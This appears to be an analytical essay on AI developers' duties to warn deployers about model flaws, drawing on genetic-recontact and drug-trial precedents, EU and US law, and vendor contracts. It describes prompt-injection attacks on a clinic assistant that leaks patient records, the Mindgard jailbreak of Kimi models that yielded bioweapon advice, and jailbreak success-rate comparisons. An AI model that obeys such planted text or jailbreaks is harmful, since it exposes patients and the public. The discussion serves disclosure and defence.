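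The usual objection, that research is not care, concerns expensive help. It gives no reason to withhold a fact that the researcher already knows and can send in a letter. A physician owes loyalty to the patient, while a researcher's first loyalty is to producing knowledge. Bombard and colleagues accept much of this. A researcher who spends the budget on extra care may leave the study's question unanswered, in which case participants took risks for nothing. American courts have mostly refused to treat researchers as owing a physician's loyalty unless they are also treating the participant. But Bombard and colleagues call the strict division a "false dichotomy", and they think researchers are abandoning the view that a participant's involvement is a transaction that ends with a signature.

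The same account can settle a case that the duties discussed so far do not cover. While searching its logs for the hidden text, the developer notices that the clinic company's own software is sending each patient's file to the wrong clinic. Neither the developer nor its model caused this fault. The developer should still tell the company, because it saw the fault in messages the company had entrusted to it, but it does not have to fix the software. If the company had paid for a service in which the developer keeps no logs, the scope would shrink, and the developer could not owe news of something it had agreed not to look at.

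However, AI developers can't use the researchers' excuse that research funds are reserved for science. Deployers pay developers for a service, and some of that money can reasonably go toward telling them when the service becomes unsafe.

### How recontact works in practice

In a European survey that Bombard and colleagues cite, 100 of 105 genetics centres had recontacted patients, but only 37 did so routinely.

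*A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* (Makhnoon, Levin and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,715 patients with uncertain genetic test results at four US cancer centres. Laboratories changed the results of 220 of them. Of the 240 reclassified variants, 213 were judged probably harmless and 27 probably dangerous. Twelve patients' care changed. Three had both breasts removed, and most of the others began more intensive screening. About one reclassification in 20 therefore changed a patient's care, which suggests that a developer should sort its updates by importance and not email every deployer about every change.

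The study also found that two patients learned of their new results three or more years late because the laboratory sent the amended report to the provider who ordered the test, and that provider never passed it on. A cloud reseller could similarly fail to pass an update on to the clinic company. *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services* (the European Society of Human Genetics' recommendations) mentions a proposal that laboratories might have a responsibility to inform clients directly. For serious updates, developers could write to the deployer and the reseller at the same time.

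Recontacting people about new findings can be hard. *Recontact to return new or updated PALB2 genetic results* (Mahajan and Lerner-Ellis, 2024) describes a project that retested 2,977 people whose earlier tests for hereditary cancer had been negative. Eighteen had a dangerous variant in another gene, PALB2. The team could not recontact eight of them, and five had already found out through other testing. Three prompted relatives to get tested.

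Reaching people does not guarantee a response either. In *Recontacting patients for multigene panel testing in hereditary cancer*, Sawyer, Creswick and colleagues (2019) posted letters to 586 former patients inviting them to discuss newer tests. About seven months later, 25 of them (4.3%) had come to an appointment. The researchers tried four versions of the letter, stressing the patient's own health, the family's, both or neither, and the wording made no significant difference. The method of contact may matter more. In a Dutch study that Bombard and colleagues describe, 36% of 151 parents contacted by telephone made an appointment, compared with 4% of 52 who got a letter. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and an invitation to a test is less alarming than news of a leak. Still, if a mitigation has failed, the developer should probably telephone the 20 customers whose models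 can open private records, which one person could do in a day.

Developers may fear that repeated corrections will make them look incompetent. In *Not Forgotten*, Gupta, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 patients whose genetic test results had changed. Many saw the update as a sign of continuing care, and it strengthened their trust in genetic testing, though they wanted better timing and more explanation. Interviews with 20 volunteers are weak evidence about corporate customers, but the finding is encouraging.

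### Are deployers more like participants or investigators?

Deployers are more like the investigators in a drug trial than the participants, although deployers and participants both depend on somebody who knows more. Participants take the drug themselves and decide whether to continue, whereas an investigator gives it to other people, receives the sponsor's warnings, changes the treatment and tells participants what they need to know. The clinic company does much the same with the model. The clinics' patients are in the participants' place, except that nobody asked for their consent.

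The developer's updates should therefore give the company technical detail that it can translate for the clinics, and make clear which parts to pass on. Information should also flow both ways. In drug trials, investigators must report serious problems to the sponsor, and in December 2025 the FDA announced guidance to help them do it. The clinic company sees the messages and the replies, so it may notice an attack before the developer does, and should report it. A sponsor whose investigator breaks the rules must secure compliance or stop supplying the drug, which is a fair precedent for restricting a deployer that ignores repeated updates.

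Consent also works differently for deployers. A participant may decline a new genetic result because it mostly concerns them, though it can also matter to their relatives, as it did for the PALB2 patients. A deployer can reasonably opt out of news about minor changes, but it should not be able to opt out of hearing that strangers are reading its patients' files.

The analogy with drug trials is weakest on secrecy. A sponsor can tell every investigator that a drug damages the liver without helping anyone do harm. An update about a model may help attackers, and a series of updates may help them more than any single one. Suppose the developer announces that its filter misses some Spanish messages, then that photographs can carry the attack, then that long messages are riskier than short ones. Each notice seems harmless, but an attacker who reads all three learns where to start. Before sending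 an update, the developer should reread it alongside the earlier ones. As with a first notice, it can often send the instruction ("stop accepting photographs today") without the reason.

Sponsors can also deliver updates more easily. They select their investigators and sign an agreement with each, while a developer may have thousands of deployers whose names only a reseller knows. Trial safety reports also go to a regulator that can ask questions, whereas deployers may have no way to tell if a developer's update plays down a problem.

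### How quickly updates should come

Fifteen days would be too slow for most updates about a model under attack. Drug reactions appear only as fast as patients take the drug, whereas attacks on PHP servers surged within an hour of the patch. The structure of the drug trial rules is more useful than their numbers, particularly the different starting points of their deadlines. The 15-day limit for an initial report starts when the sponsor decides that a finding qualifies, so a sponsor can deliberate for a month without missing it. The 7-day limit for deaths starts when the information arrives.

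For models, the second kind of clock should apply to evidence of exploitation and news that a recommended mitigation has failed. Telling deployers within about a day of receiving credible information seems reasonable, even if the developer can only say that it is still checking. News of a fix's side effect could wait a few days unless the side effect endangers someone. When the news only relaxes an earlier instruction, the developer can take longer to check it, since a deployer that reconnects its records too early may lose them. But the developer should not wait for certainty while thousands of staff do the work by hand.

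Developers do not need to email deployers about every change in a severity rating. Bombard and colleagues cite studies in which laboratories disagreed about the same genetic variants 39% to 66% of the time, and jailbreak scales can also give conflicting ratings. If a rating moves from "medium" to "high" because the rater switched frameworks, a note on a public page is enough, but developers should tell deployers directly if the rating rose because the attack has become easier.

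### When the duty ends

The duty to give updates cannot last forever, but three obvious places to end it come too early.

Deployers still need updates after the developer releases a fix. A fix seldom stops an attack altogether, so they need to know if it works less well than expected. The developer may also discover earlier attacks. If its engineers find in January that someone used the attack against clinics in October, those clinics may have to tell patients whose records leaked, even if the new model behaves well.

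A second is the end of support, when the developer retires the model. Nobody can attack a hosted model once it is shut down, so the developer has no reason to keep testing it. The genetics society's rule that there is no duty to hunt for new information seems right here. But if the developer happens to find evidence of an old leak, it should still tell deployers. It should also warn them if the successor model has the same flaw, since many will have switched to that model to escape it.

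The third is the deployer's departure. Suppose the clinic company switches to a competitor in February and the developer finds the October attack in March. The genetics society would end a researcher's responsibility when the study protocol closes or when researchers remove the details that would let them find the participant. But a sponsor that stops a trial for safety reasons has to notify even investigators who left years ago. The sponsor's rule fits better because the company still has the patients, and switching did not protect records that had already leaked. The developer still owes the company notice of the attack, but not news about fixes or new versions.

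A good-faith effort to reach a former customer should be enough, such as emailing the last known security contact and calling if the email bounces. The Common Rule requires researchers to tell participants, when appropriate, what happens if they withdraw and how to end their participation in an orderly way. A contract could similarly state how long the developer will keep a former deployer's contact details, and ask for an address that will still work after the employee who set up the account leaves.

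Keeping logs longer lets a developer detect older attacks, but logs of patients' messages are themselves worth stealing. Keeping a former customer's contact address for several years and the messages for a few months seems a sensible compromise. Once the messages are deleted, the developer may be unable to tell a former customer whether it was attacked. The developer should explain this when the customer leaves, so that the customer can save its own copy in case it wants to investigate later.

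## Models whose weights the developer cannot take back

A company that leaves one developer may switch to an open-weight model and run its own copy. If the clinic company did this, the new model's developer might not know that the clinics existed. It would have no customer account for the company, no logs of patients' messages and no way to change the copy on the company's servers.

Open-weight models also reach deployers by routes the developer can still influence. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes weights but also runs Kimi on its own servers, and it owes customers of that service everything the developer of a hosted model would owe them. Cloud companies such as Together AI also host Kimi. Moonshot can call the main ones, which know who their customers are, so only private copies are really out of reach.

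### What the developer can still do

The developer has no contact list for people with private copies, so it has to notify them publicly. It can put a warning at the top of the model's download page, though most of these people have no reason to visit that page again.

These deployers also need more detail than hosted customers do, because the developer has no logs of their use to search. The clinic company would have to search its own messages, and it can't do that without knowing what the attack looks like. But thieves can read the same details, and they can practise on their own copy of the model as often as they like with nobody watching. Instead of a working example of the attack, the developer could publish a small program that flags suspicious messages, which would reveal less.

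The case for keeping a jailbreak secret is weaker for open-weight models. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, people can probably remove the safeguards from any such model. A terrorist with a private copy therefore doesn't need a jailbreak, and secrecy mostly protects deployers whose users might try the jailbreak on their products.

The developer can delete the weights from its own page, but copies that others have downloaded will keep working. Deployers therefore avoid the kind of sudden withdrawal that Fable 5's customers went through, but criminals can keep using the model too.

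Updates are easier, since the developer can post them on the same page as the warning. Deciding when to stop them is harder, because people may run an open-weight model for as long as they have a computer that can load it. It seems reasonable for a developer to announce a date after which it will stop testing the model and will only post warnings about serious flaws it hears of.

### From a base model to adapted versions

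A developer fixes an open-weight model by publishing a new file, but many deployers could not simply install it because they run an adapted version. Suppose a health software firm trains the published base model on medical conversations and publishes the result. Someone else compresses that version to run on cheaper machines, and a clinic company downloads the compressed file.

The developer then takes three weeks to publish a repaired base model. The health firm needs two weeks to repeat its medical training on the new base, the third party needs a week to compress the model again, and the company needs two weeks of testing. The fix reaches the clinics after eight weeks if everyone hears about it and does their part. If the health firm has lost interest in the project, the fix never arrives.

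The flaw itself probably passes down the chain more reliably. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's testers found that a jailbreak posted on social media for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek trained both models and had the opportunity to fix the problem. A firm that only wants to add medical knowledge to a model seems even less likely to remove a flaw by accident.

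Adaptation can also add flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, mentions a model trained to give insecure coding advice that later produced unsafe instructions on unrelated subjects. So the base developer can't promise that an adapted version is safe, even if the base model is.

Because the health firm trained and released a model, it is also a developer. It owes the clinic company notice of any flaw it learns about, including flaws inherited from the base model. It should name the base model and version it started from, so that the company can follow the base developer's warnings directly. The base developer can help by testing a few popular adaptations and publishing the results. It doesn't owe a repair for each adaptation, just as the developer of a hosted model doesn't owe repairs for changes a customer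 makes.

### Moonshot and Mindgard

In July 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24, 2026) retells the BBC's report of the case. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later. Mindgard published its findings on September 12, 47 days after the first email and close to the 45 days that CERT/CC allows. According to Mindgard, Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment in September.

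Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the matter internally, welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard. It wrote to Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. This may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards hold. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a later Moonshot model in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. It complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when they used a simple manipulation.

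It is not certain that both models Mindgard tested have public weights. Ubicloud, a cloud company, lists K2.6 as open-weight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 16 as K3's release date and says its weights were due by July 27, the day Mindgard sent its first email. Moonshot has since published them under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. But the press accounts don't make clear whether "K3 Swarm" is a separate model or just a way of running K3 on Moonshot's own servers.

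Those accounts don't mention any notice to deployers either. Moonshot may have warned some of them privately. If it didn't, businesses running K2.6 probably learned of the problem from Mindgard's blog or the news.

Most deployers wouldn't much care that K2.6 could discuss assassinations, and Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the researchers did not establish whether the advice would have worked. But Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computers connected to it and reach the internet. When a deployer runs a private copy, those computers belong to the deployer. A business that had let K2.6 run code for its customers would have wanted to turn that off at once, and could have done so without a fix from Moonshot. A short warning on the download page in early August would have been enough to prompt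 this.

### How open and closed models compare

Open-weight models also tend to be more vulnerable to prompt injection than closed ones, according to iAfrica's report on Gray Swan's tracker. The table combines iAfrica's figures with one from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The last column converts them into a success rate per attack, assuming every attack has the same independent chance of success.

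| Model | Weights | Compromised within 15 attacks | Implied rate per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Closed | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Closed | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Open | 94.3% | 17.4% |

On that rough assumption, an attacker who sent one message to each of the 300 clinics would succeed at about 52 of them with Nemotron, 20 with Kimi and probably none with either Gemini model.

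Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also gives results from a public competition in late November, in which people tried to break 24 models. Attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time against Nemotron, the least resistant model, and 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant.

Closed models also vary widely in how hard they are to jailbreak, so publishing the weights is not the only reason for these gaps. For example, in tests described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while more than $14,200 of searching found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Conley and Chang (2026) argue in *Proprietary Problems* that single-prompt tests are not enough to judge a closed model, because testing over several turns gives a different ranking.

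Open-weight models also differ in how well they resist attacks. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* reports on a 2025 Cisco study of attacks spread over several messages. The attacks succeeded 25.86% of the time on a Google model and 92.78% on one from the French company Mistral. Cisco's researchers credited Google's emphasis on safety for its lower rate, though the Google model was also very small, which may have limited what it could say. They noted that Meta had deliberately left businesses building on its Llama models to tailor the safeguards.

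A policy like Meta's is defensible if deployers know about it. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, told reporters that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". A developer that leaves alignment work to others should say so plainly and publish how often attacks succeed against the model as released, to give deployers a baseline.

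### Does inability excuse the developer?

I think a developer has no duty to recall or repair a file on a stranger's computer, because it can't, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible ("ought implies can"). But this excuses rather little. Although Moonshot could not have recalled K2.6 in August, it could have answered Mindgard's emails and posted a warning.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, but it chose to publish them. Suppose a man agrees to feed his neighbour's cat and then carelessly drops her key down a drain. He can't get in, but he should at least ring her, and he was wrong to be careless with the key. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes weights has to do more of its work before release, because it will be able to do less afterwards.

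But the man had already made a promise, and the developer may not have. A business that downloads open weights knows that nobody can recall them, and may have chosen them for that reason. It can hardly complain later that the developer gave up control. That complaint is much stronger on behalf of the people whom a criminal might harm with the model, because they never agreed to anything.

Finding a flaw before release would protect all deployers from it, whether they use a hosted model or run their own copies. Suppose instead that the flaw is found after release, 1,000 deployers use the model, and a fix takes three weeks. If the model is hosted, they are exposed for a combined 21,000 days. If they run their own copies, and half of those still on the old version switch each month after the fix comes out, the total is about 64,000 days. Owners of PHP servers seem to have updated more slowly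 than that.

Offering a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights is one practical way to find flaws early. Moonshot did this with K3, planning a gap of 11 days, and UK AISI and CAISI used the interval to test the model's hacking abilities. Eleven days is short, and outside testers need a developer that responds to their messages. Before release, a developer could also check the model against FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI presents the list as a minimum, so passing would not show that the model is secure.

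Defenders of open weights have a good counterargument, that publication lets deployers inspect the model, retrain it, keep an old version to rerun an attack, and go on working if the developer disappears, none of which they could otherwise do. Goodin's principle partly supports them, because a deployer that can repair the model itself depends less on the developer.

How useful this is depends on the deployer. A large bank might retrain a model within weeks, but the clinic company probably has no one who knows how. It could more easily rewrite the system prompt. SplxAI reports that doing this raised an older Kimi model's security score from 1.55% to 59.52% and its safety score from 4.47% to 82.70%. Although SplxAI sells the tool that did the rewriting, it thinks the model still needs a security update from the developer. Customers of a hosted model can usually rewrite their system prompts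 too, so this option isn't specific to open weights.

Even a bank with excellent engineers may miss a flaw that the developer already knows about, so deployers' ability to inspect a model reduces the developer's duty to repair it much more than the duty to warn about it. A student who publishes a small model for free owes less testing than a company that advertises one to hospitals (and EU law exempts some open-source models from certain requirements), but the student can post a warning just as easily.

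### Substitutes for an address list

Some developers ask for a name and an email address before letting users download a model. This lets them warn the people who registered, but it misses anyone who got the file from somebody else, and some users will give a false name. Registration works best if it is quick and the developer uses the addresses only for security notices.

Warnings can also go where deployers already look. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that a version of Kimi K2, developed by Moonshot and deployed by Together AI, passed 98 of 256 tests of whether planted instructions could make it express hatred of humans. A deployer could find this entry by searching for its model, but would still have to work out what to do. Model-sharing sites could do better by showing a warning on the page of every version that lists the flawed model as its base. The software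 that loads a model could also check a public list of known flaws each time it starts, which would reach deployers that never go back to the site.

Deployers need to know which file they have to tell whether a warning applies to it. A developer can sign each release with a cryptographic key so that anyone can confirm a file is the original and match it to a warning. Any change to the weights breaks the match, so anyone who modifies the model has to sign their own version and name the base model. According to Help Net Security, developers are also testing identifiers hidden inside the weights, which could help trace outputs to a particular model but remain fragile.

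Published defences are probably the most useful substitute, because they don't have to pass down the chain of adapted versions. VentureBeat notes that Meta keeps its defence against prompt injection separate from its open weights. The clinic company could put such a filter in front of its compressed medical model the same evening, instead of waiting eight weeks. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) also recommends layered protections for open-weight models. Attackers can download a public filter too and test attacks against it until one gets through, so the clinic company should still limit which records the assistant can open.

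## Which of these duties are legally binding

A deployer can enforce one of these duties in court only if a statute, court-made rule or contract term covers it. Since 2024, governments have written many rules about flaws in AI and other software, but most require the developer to tell a public authority, which may not pass the news on. The clinic company needs to know whether each rule also requires the developer to tell deployers.

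| Rule | Whom the developer must tell | What triggers the duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Deployers and authorities | A high-risk AI system breaks the Act's requirements | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Firms that build on the model | No trigger, since the developer must always keep its documentation current | In force |
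| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Authorities | A serious incident | In force for the most advanced models |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Authorities and users | Attackers exploit a vulnerability, or a severe security incident occurs | In force since September 11, 2026, but rarely covers hosted models |
| EU data protection law, Article 33 | The business whose data it handles | A breach of personal data | In force |
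| US tort law on warnings after sale | Users it can identify | A substantial risk of injury or property damage | Varies by state |
| California's SB 53 | State authorities | A critical safety incident | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities | A safety incident | Starts on January 1, 2027 |

### The AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the developer is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The clinic company is a "downstream provider" because it builds the model into its own system, and the clinics are the deployers.

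Article 20 of the EU AI Act has the fullest set of duties. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities (European Commission, *Article 20*, text as of July 2026).

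But these duties fall on the provider of the system. The company would have to tell the clinics about the records flaw, but the developer would not have to tell the company unless the developer itself sold a high-risk system. A system counts as high-risk if certain EU product safety laws cover it or if its use falls in one of eight listed areas (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). An assistant that sorts patients' messages by urgency might qualify, but one that only books appointments probably wouldn't. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

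Even then, the company would depend on the developer. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on how to build hiring software that complies with the Act. They note that the system's provider is responsible for compliance but may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The clinic company could therefore have a legal duty to correct a flaw that only the developer can explain.

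According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must keep documentation up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build the model into their systems, so that they understand its "capabilities and limitations". Developers do not owe this documentation to a business whose staff only use a chatbot. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are also exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk.

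It is unclear whether this amounts to a duty to warn. A trick that makes the model leak files 3 times in 10 is surely a limitation, so documentation that leaves it out is no longer up to date. But "make available" might only require the developer to put a file where the company can find it.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) makes the duty a little more concrete. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to updating their documentation when relevant information changes and to answering downstream providers' requests for necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. They can still protect trade secrets. The company can only ask about a flaw it has heard of, and 14 days is slow. On the earlier invented figures, in which criminals are 10% likely to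 have the trick already, the clinics would face about an 11% chance of an attack while they waited for the answer.

A company that gets no answer can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The company must identify itself, show that it is a downstream provider and give its reasons. The Commission can fine a developer, but the company would get no compensation. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* adds that the Commission can enforce these rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

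Article 55, which covers only the most advanced models, requires developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the deadlines for signatories:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
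- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The signatory then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

None of these reports go to deployers. Under the code, developers should make it easy for downstream firms to report incidents to them or to the authorities, but its section on incidents has no provision for developers to tell downstream firms anything. A flaw that nobody has exploited isn't an incident, so the developer would not have to report the records flaw on the first day. If somebody then stole thousands of records, the developer would probably have to report to the AI Office within days, but would still not have to tell the clinics under this rule.

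### The Cyber Resilience Act and hosted models

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, contains a much clearer duty to users. Under Article 14, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and explain what they can do about it. If the manufacturer doesn't do so promptly, the national incident response team may tell them instead. A similar rule would be useful for AI models because it wouldn't leave the decision to tell users wholly to the developer.

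According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning to the response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a full notification. But Article 14 of the Act sets no number of hours for notifying users.

According to Jones Day (2026), the reporting duties cover products already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that they continue after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, and that a customer complaint or news story can start the reporting period. That continuing duty is close to what deployers need after a developer retires a model. But it begins only when attackers exploit the vulnerability or a severe incident occurs, so a manufacturer that finds a dangerous flaw before then has no duty to users under Article 14.

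The bigger problem for deployers is that the Act rarely covers a hosted model. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026. Software falls within the Act only if it reaches users in a way that lets them run it on their side, for instance by downloading it. Software that runs remotely is usually outside the Act, except for remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that its product needs to work.

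Suppose the developer sells a desktop app that sends each question to its own model. The model probably falls under the Act, because the app can't work without it. The clinic company reaches the same model through the API, so the Act probably doesn't help it. Even if the company sold an installable app to the clinics, Prighter's *Recital 12* would exclude cloud services that somebody else designed outside the app maker's responsibility. One flaw in one model could therefore entitle the developer's app users to a warning but not the company that connected the model to patient files. (The guidance isn't binding, and a court might disagree with it.)

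Open-weight models fit the Act's definition of a product better because people download them, although whether a file of parameters counts as software is unsettled. The Act generally doesn't cover free software, but the guidance treats it as commercial if the supplier uses it to make money from other products or demands personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Asking for an email address only to send security warnings should therefore not make a model commercial by itself. If the Act covers some open weights, its duty to warn would apply to models the developer can't change, but usually not to models it could fix quickly.

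For cloud services, Recital 12 points to another law, Directive 2022/2555 (NIS2). NIS2 requires the companies it covers to tell their customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents that could disrupt the service. They must also tell customers who may be affected by a significant cyber threat what they can do about it. This second duty would suit the clinic company, because a threat can exist before anyone has carried out an attack. However, each member state applies NIS2 through its own legislation, and it is unclear whether selling access to a model always makes a developer a cloud provider.

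### Breaches of personal data

Data protection law gives the clinic company its firmest right to hear from the developer, but only after a data breach. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that handles personal data on another's behalf to notify the other company of a breach "without undue delay". If the developer processes patients' messages for the clinic company and discovers that an attacker has made the model send out records, it must tell the clinic company.

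HIPAA, the US health privacy law, creates a similar chain of reporting duties. A business that handles patient data for a clinic must notify the clinic of a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days. Its contracts must also require its subcontractors to report security incidents to it. These duties help a deployer only if the developer has agreed to handle patient data on those terms, and a deployer that shares patient data without such an agreement may itself break the law.

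A flaw by itself is not a breach under either law. If the developer finds a flaw but chooses not to search its logs, it may never learn of a breach that it would have to report.

### Missing updates and the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even without proof that they were at fault. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it covers software however it reaches the user, including through the cloud. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive will apply only to products that reach the market after that date.

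According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A failure to update a product can make it defective. According to Prighter's *Recital 31*, from the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer could be liable if a lack of security updates after sale causes damage. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from missing updates that were within its control.

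The clinic company can't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists personal injury and damage to property used for both private and work purposes among the damage covered. Psychological injury counts if doctors recognise it as a medical condition, but an invasion of privacy does not count by itself. A patient whose records leaked would therefore usually have to rely on data protection law. A patient harmed because a retrained model overlooked an urgent message could have a claim under the directive.

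That patient could sue the clinic company as the maker of the assistant. The developer might be liable too, since the directive covers the manufacturer of a defective component that the product's maker built in. If the company paid, it could try to recover a share from the developer, which is called recourse. A small software firm can agree in advance with the product's maker that the maker won't seek recourse. The directive gives large developers no such protection, so the outcome depends on national law and the two companies' contract.

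The directive could still protect deployers indirectly, because a developer that may have to pay injured patients has a reason to warn the deployer that can prevent the injuries.

### Warnings and recalls in US tort law

US courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. It is not a statute, and states differ on how much of it they follow. Under section 10, a seller can be liable for failing to warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. That requires four conditions:

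1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to persons or property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
3. A warning can reach them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The last three conditions are easy to meet in the clinic case if the company is a direct customer. The developer has the company's email address, the company doesn't know about the hidden text, and it can disconnect the records within the hour. If the company bought access through a reseller, the developer may have to ask the reseller to forward the warning. For someone with a private copy of an open-weight model, the second condition may not be met at all.

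The first condition is the hardest to meet, because a leak of records seldom injures anyone physically or damages property, and tort law generally leaves purely financial losses to contracts. The developer might therefore owe a warning about a model that overlooks patients with chest pain but not about one that publishes patients' diagnoses. This is an odd result for AI, since much of the harm it can do is not physical.

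It is also unclear whether a hosted model is a product, because the Restatement excludes services. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, treating the app as a product where her claims concerned its design. Other courts may decide differently, especially when one business sells model access to another.

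The duty to recall in section 11 is much narrower. It applies only when a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires a recall, or when the seller undertakes one voluntarily. Even then, the seller is liable only if it handles the recall unreasonably. The June order on Fable 5 restricted exports, so it was not clearly a recall order. Ordinarily, a developer that leaves a flawed model running breaches no duty to recall it, although it might still be liable for selling a defective model or for failing to warn.

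The narrow rule on recalls makes sense for cars and refrigerators, which are expensive to collect. That reason is weaker for a hosted model, which is easy to switch off, but Fable 5's customers would not have welcomed a rule that made developers withdraw models whenever a lawsuit seemed likely. The rule about voluntary recalls is more useful to deployers. If a developer announces that it has withdrawn a flawed version but carelessly leaves it running for customers pinned to it, people injured by that version might have a claim.

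### Reporting laws in the United States and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law mostly covers catastrophes and events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, so a leak from 300 clinics would fall far short of the reporting threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires developers to report to the state, but within 72 hours.

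Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closer to protecting deployers. It would have required a developer that discovered a risk of discrimination in a high-risk system to tell the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days. The rule covered only that kind of flaw, and a bank could have gone on wrongly rejecting applicants while the developer took up to 90 days to report the problem. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law before it took effect.

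China's 2023 measures on generative AI services also require providers to report to the government, as well as to promptly remove unlawful content and retrain their models where necessary, according to a survey of developers' practices by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. If Moonshot had reported its models' advice on assassinations under that rule, businesses running Kimi would have been no better informed.

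### What contracts promise

A contract can fill most of these gaps, and the deployer can enforce it without waiting for a regulator. The deployer needs a contract because it is usually accountable to its own customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

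The standard business terms that three large developers published in 2025 compare roughly like this:

| | Anthropic | Google Cloud | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security notice | Breaches of the customer's data | Breaches of the customer's data | Breaches of the customer's data |
| Suspension | Allowed for attacks, security risks and legal bars, with reasonable efforts to give notice | Allowed at once in some cases, with the reason on request | Allowed for security and legal reasons |
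| Retirement of models | At least 60 days' notice | 12 months' notice for ending a service, unless a materially similar one replaces it | Dates published in advance, such as three months for a preview of GPT-4.5 |

None of the three developers seems to have promised to warn customers about a flaw in the model itself. All three promised to report breaches of customer data, which is roughly what data protection law already requires. Their promises about retiring models are the most specific, but Google's 12-month promise may protect deployers less than it appears to, since a new model is arguably a materially similar replacement for the old one.

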